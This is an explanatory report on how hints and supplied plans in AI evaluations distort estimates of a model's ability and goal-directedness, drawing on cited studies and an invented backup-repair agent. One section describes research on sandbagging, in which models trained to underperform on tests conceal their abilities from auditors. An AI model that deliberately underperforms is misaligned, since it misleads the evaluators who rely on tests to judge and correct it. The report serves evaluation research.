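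A test's format can also reveal that its problems have solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems that their authors had already solved. An agent that knows how the challenge works can infer that every problem is solvable, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

Elaborate prompts are not always necessary. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced 372 results, almost all from a single agent and a single prompt. To measure the effect of the assumption in the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI would have to run the prompt repeatedly with and without that sentence and count the failures. When OpenAI published ten other proofs in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

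In ordinary tests, an evaluator can avoid giving this help by adding a sentence such as "This may not be possible; if it isn't, report why." To keep the sentence true, the test should include some tasks that are impossible.

### How little information unlocks a skill

If a tiny amount of information produces a large improvement, the model must already have had most of the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by limiting how many of a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, could change during training. Adjusting only 10 to 100 parameters, chosen at random, recovered up to half of the improvement from training all of them, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

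Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information in bits. The model sees training examples one at a time and predicts each answer before learning from it. If it gives the correct answer a probability *p*, that example costs −log₂ *p* bits, so surprising answers cost more. After training, the researchers measure the average cost of new examples. The *excess description length* is then

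EDL = total cost of the *n* training examples − *n* × average cost of a new example after training

Suppose four examples take 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, a total of 6, and new examples take 0.5 bits each after training. The excess description length is 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 bits. This is the information from the examples that the model can use on new cases. If the labels are random, the examples contain no such information, and the expected excess is zero.

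Donoway and colleagues also explain how one example can be enough. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what the user wants. If a model can already give all three answers, it needs only one example to learn which to use, much as in task recognition. Experiments in *Bits That Count* showed the same pattern on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. A few bits of information in a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance, and bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

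This argument works for broad skills but not for single facts. One example can't contain a method for solving thousands of arithmetic problems, so a model that solves them after seeing the example must have had most of the method already. Maisy's ten-digit combination contains only about 33 bits, but it is still entirely new to her. The name dbkeep is also short, but that doesn't show whether the agent already knew it.

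Models learn an answer format quickly, which can look like unlocking a skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their measure also depends on the training method and applies to training, not prompts. An evaluator could use it to find out whether a model has a latent skill, but not whether a particular sentence in a prompt would have brought that skill out.

### When the tests disagree

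Suppose the backup agent repairs the backup in 20 of 100 runs without hints and in 90 of 100 with both hints.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Its own plan replaces both hints | 29 of 100 repairs |
| It chooses the true plan from four | 88 of 100 correct |
| "Check your assumptions" replaces both hints | 22 of 100 repairs |
| It makes 1,000 attempts without hints | Tries dbkeep in 6 and the dummy dbhold in 5 |

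The agent nearly always recognises the true plan but seldom produces it. It may know dbkeep but not think of it, or know nothing about dbkeep and pick the plan with the most sensible steps. The evaluator can check by making the four plans identical except for the program's name. If the agent then chooses correctly about 25% of the time, it had been judging the steps. If it still chooses correctly, it knows something about the program, and the hint at least partly reminded it.

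In a goal-only run, recognizing dbkeep helps the agent only if it lists the installed programs and finds dbkeep among them. The records of these runs show how often it does that and what it does next.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot tell whether a hint supplied the knowledge or brought it out. Donoway and colleagues note that, before training, a model with a latent ability can behave identically to a model without it. If the model succeeds after training on one or two similar repairs, that might show it already had the knowledge, but if it needs thousands, it may have learned the skill from them. If every test fails, the evaluator can report only that the model did not show the knowledge with the prompts and number of attempts used.

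## How supplied help distorts verdicts about an agent's goals

To judge whether an agent was pursuing a goal, evaluators compare what it did with what it was able to do. Hints in the ability test raise the estimate of its ability, so the agent seems to have held back more than it did. Evaluators can calculate how large this error can be using a published score for goal-directedness.

### Performance as a share of ability

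Everitt and colleagues, who built the simulated world of blocks described earlier, define *goal-directedness* as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Each term is an average over many runs. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random choices scores 0.

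In one task, the agent has to pick two of four blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Each block's height is drawn uniformly from 5 to 10 cm, so a random pair makes a 15 cm tower on average and the tallest pair makes a 17 cm one. Suppose measuring errors would limit a model to an average of 16.8 cm even if it measured as carefully as it could, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A less accurate model whose best possible average is 16.2 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

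Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities by testing the parts of each task separately. For the tower, they asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest.

Their other tasks involve dividing all the blocks between two towers of roughly equal height. In the simplest version, the model knows the blocks' heights and only has to state an arrangement. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers while the environment randomly alters some of its moves and interrupts it with passages from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, the model must also measure the blocks itself. The separate tests for these tasks covered listing the possible arrangements, calculating a tower's height, picking the best arrangement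 from a list and building a specified one.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

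The score differed from plain success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they had to choose the arrangement and build it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its measuring ability should have allowed.

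### What the subtasks give away

A tester who asks for the height of block *c* has already decided that heights matter and that the model should measure this one carefully. In the full task, the model has to decide this itself. The separate tests therefore supply part of a plan by breaking the task into steps. A model that measures well when asked but carelessly in the full task may lack motivation, or it may not have worked out how much accuracy matters.

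Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model can see how the parts combine into the whole. If it can't, a poor result may reflect weak planning instead of weak goal-directedness. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark fits this finding, since it named the step that the model then skipped.

The prompts had helped the models, though. In the tasks with two towers, some models did not reliably understand that their first arrangement might not be the best, so Everitt and colleagues added a plan hint, which they call a nudge. It appears to be a sentence saying that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution, and so "effectively requires you to assess all possible configurations". The prompts for measuring tasks also include a knowledge hint that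 several readings give a better idea of the true height.

Both hints also appear in the prompts for the full tasks, so they don't inflate only the ability estimate. This makes the comparison fairer than one between a hinted test and an uninstructed run. But the scores measure the performance of models that have already been told to compare arrangements and repeat measurements.

Another check had a similar limitation. Models sometimes do worse in long conversations, which could have explained the careless measuring. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time in a single conversation, then asked them to build. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task alone, so conversation length can't be the full explanation. However, the experimenters had chosen the steps and their order, so we would expect the improvement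 whether a model doesn't bother to measure carefully or doesn't include careful measurement in its plan.

### Two scores for one agent

The formula can be adapted to the invented backup agent, although the adaptation is this report's own. Everitt and colleagues score only goals that the prompt states, whereas here the actual performance comes from runs in which nobody mentioned backups. An agent that typed random commands would practically never repair a backup, so random performance is zero. The score is then the success rate in uninstructed runs divided by the success rate in the instructed test:

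- with the hinted test as the measure of ability, 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20
- with the goal-only test as the measure of ability, 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90

The agent behaves the same way in both calculations. A score of 0.20 means the agent can save the backup but mostly isn't aiming to, and 0.90 means it is aiming to but can barely do it. The company would probably respond to the lower score by retraining the agent's goals, and to the higher one by teaching it about backup software.

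Chance can't account for the difference. With 100 runs in each condition, approximate 95% intervals are 0.13 to 0.31 for the lower score and 0.5 to 1.6 for the higher one.

Part of the higher interval lies above 1, which should be impossible because no agent can do more than it is able to. Everitt and colleagues point out that a score above 1 would indicate that the tester had misjudged the agent's capabilities. If the agent had made only 9 repairs in 100 runs of the goal-only test, the score would be 2, and the tester would know that the test had probably missed some of the agent's ability.

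An overestimate of ability produces no such warning, because any ability figure above 0.18 gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.20 looks like an ordinary finding about a half-hearted agent. The tester can discover the mistake only by checking the prompt or rerunning the test without the hints.

The distortion is greatest for an agent that can't reach the goal without help. Suppose a second agent repairs the backup in 90 of 100 hinted runs but never in uninstructed runs or in the goal-only test. Dividing by the goal-only figure gives a score of 0/0, which is undefined. That is the right result, because an agent that can't reach a goal gives no evidence of whether it is aiming at it. Dividing by the hinted figure gives 0/0.90, or zero, which makes the agent appear completely indifferent to the backup.

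Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the problem using the example of a stone that craves cheese. Because the stone can't move, it behaves the same as a stone without the craving. They accept that conditioning on ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory handle such cases. But they deny that anybody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because an observer can describe a goal in more or less detail. The backup agent might be aiming to keep some recent copy of the database, and last night's copy would meet that goal. The agent would then score poorly on "a complete backup from tonight" however well it pursued its own version of the goal, and removing the hints would not correct the score.

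### When help makes inability look like a choice

A more worrying explanation of poor performance is that a model is concealing what it can do, and evaluators sometimes look for this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those. In one method, the second team trained each model on a single worked example from a test and treated a large improvement as a sign that the model had been concealing its ability.

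Honest models also improved. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team still judged that it was hiding its ability. In later analysis, training on one example raised most of the models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example. Training on an example changes the model itself, unlike putting one in a prompt, but testers make the same mistake in both cases when they supply a way to succeed and then treat the success as evidence that the model was hiding its ability.

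Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, draws a similar conclusion from explicit requests. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 300 stories and pieces of practical advice about everyday difficulties, such as a project running late. None contained a *non-causal* solution, in which the difficulty disappears through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence, or for no reason. When asked outright for such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 attempts. Shigemura concludes that the models can produce these solutions but that something in the way they generate text suppresses them.

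One of the two requests asked for examples "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence". A model could satisfy it by repeating the examples in the prompt, and Shigemura doesn't report the results of the two requests separately. The models were surely trained on plenty of stories in which a god rescues the hero, so they probably have the ability. But the requests asked for a list of examples, while the ordinary prompts asked for a story or advice, so the two kinds of prompt tested different tasks.

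The evidence for suppression is weaker still. Someone giving advice about a late project can leave out miracles without suppressing the thought of one. Shigemura also rated all 300 texts alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, which makes a result of zero more likely. As Shigemura notes, the study didn't include prompts that explicitly allowed supernatural elements. A goal-only test could use the original story prompts and add that nothing in the story may explain how the problem was solved. The model would have to think of such an ending itself.

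### When a bare prompt hides an ability

Testers who give no help risk the opposite error, because an agent may fail a goal-only test that it could have passed. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, makes this criticism of the Tower of Hanoi experiments by Shojaee and colleagues. When another user repeated them, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long". The automatic scoring counted such an answer as a failure, the same as one with an illegal move.

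Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original study, for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they almost always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models could produce the method, which a score of zero would have led a tester to doubt. Because many textbooks contain the program, writing it doesn't show that a model could have listed all 32,767 moves without a mistake.

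Lawsen also found that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle in the study had no solution, because the boat was too small for the number of passengers. The models received a zero for these too.

If a test underestimates an agent's ability, the agent's goal-directedness score is too high. Suppose the backup agent could make the repair in 60% of runs, but in most of those it stops to ask whether it may change the backup settings, and nobody answers. The goal-only test puts its ability at 20%, so the agent scores 0.90 instead of 0.30. The evaluator concludes that the agent did nearly everything it could, and misses that it usually knew what to do but did something else. Although the underestimate is large, the score stays below 1, so it doesn't alert the evaluator to the error either.

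Testers can address this problem by removing the agent's reasons for stopping without telling it how to proceed. Permission to change the settings is a constraint on the task, so it belongs in the goal specification. Testers can also allow longer answers and urge the agent to keep trying, as Everitt and colleagues did with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Checking ability before judging goals

Arghal and colleagues tested what their maze agent could do before drawing conclusions about its goal. They first used mazes in which fog hid any square the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for known dead ends, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking also retraced its steps for no reason. Arghal and colleagues could not tell whether the agent was unable to reach the goal efficiently or was not pursuing the goal, so they switched to mazes that it could see in full.

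GPT-OSS-20B chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The prompt had explained the key and the door, so this result shows that the agent can fit an intermediate step into its route but doesn't show whether it could discover what a key is for.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in nearly all of these mazes, so the detours probably weren't due to a lack of ability. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

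They also trained a separate program to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The agent may have made those moves because it was heading for the goal but was mistaken about the layout. The figure is rough because the program identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, with four directions to choose from, some wrong moves will match the map by chance.

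This approach gives the agent no help, because the runs that show its behaviour also provide the evidence of what it knew. An evaluator could do something similar for the backup agent by reading the records of the 82 runs without a repair. A run in which the agent read the error message and kept installing updates is stronger evidence that it lacks the goal than a run in which it never opened the log.

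Another option is to choose tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prefers red objects and has to pick whichever of two pots contains more money. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but only a strong preference will make it choose the red pot if the blue one holds $200. Practically any language model can tell which number is larger, so the mistakes measure the preference, and hints can hardly raise the score. This works well for simple choices, but an evaluator who wants to know why an agent left a difficult repair undone can't substitute an easy repair.

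### Hinted failure and hinted success

Success with hints is weaker evidence that an agent can do a task alone than success without them, while failure despite hints is stronger evidence that it can't. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be able to do a task alone, to be able to do it only with a plan, or to be unable to do it even with a plan, and that these three kinds of agent would succeed in 95%, 90% and 2% of runs with the plan, respectively. The table shows how the tester should update these probabilities after one run with the plan.

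| The agent can do the task | Before the run | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 33% | 51% | 4% |
| Only with a plan | 33% | 48% | 9% |
| Not even with a plan | 33% | 1% | 87% |

If an agent succeeds with a supplied plan, it can almost certainly carry out that plan. But the success is little evidence of whether the agent needed the plan, which is what a verdict about its goals depends on. If the agent fails, it very probably couldn't have done the task alone, because an agent that can find a method and carry it out can normally carry out a method it is given.

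Some experiments use this reasoning to isolate one kind of failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the prompt contains a list of keys, each with a value. At every turn, the tester names the keys to look up, and the model adds their values to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or remember any facts from its training, so a wrong total means it made a mistake in carrying out the steps.

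*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The prompt tells the model to find which disk to move at each step by writing the move's number in binary and locating the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, as it did in the experiments by Shojaee and colleagues. This pattern is consistent with small random errors accumulating.

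A hint can also cause an agent to fail. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a task in which Qwen3 235B had to retrieve six facts from a database and did worse after the testers added hints. It began to capitalise values such as "active", which the instructions had given in lower case, and stopped checking its assumptions against entries in the database. Testers can detect this by also running the task without hints, since an agent that succeeds only without them is clearly able to do the task.

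Lawsen's examples show the need to also check that the task has a solution and that the agent didn't stop early. If an agent doesn't try to repair a failed backup in uninstructed runs, and repeatedly fails to repair it when trying to follow a sound plan, it very probably could not have made the repair, so its inaction is no evidence that it lacked the goal.
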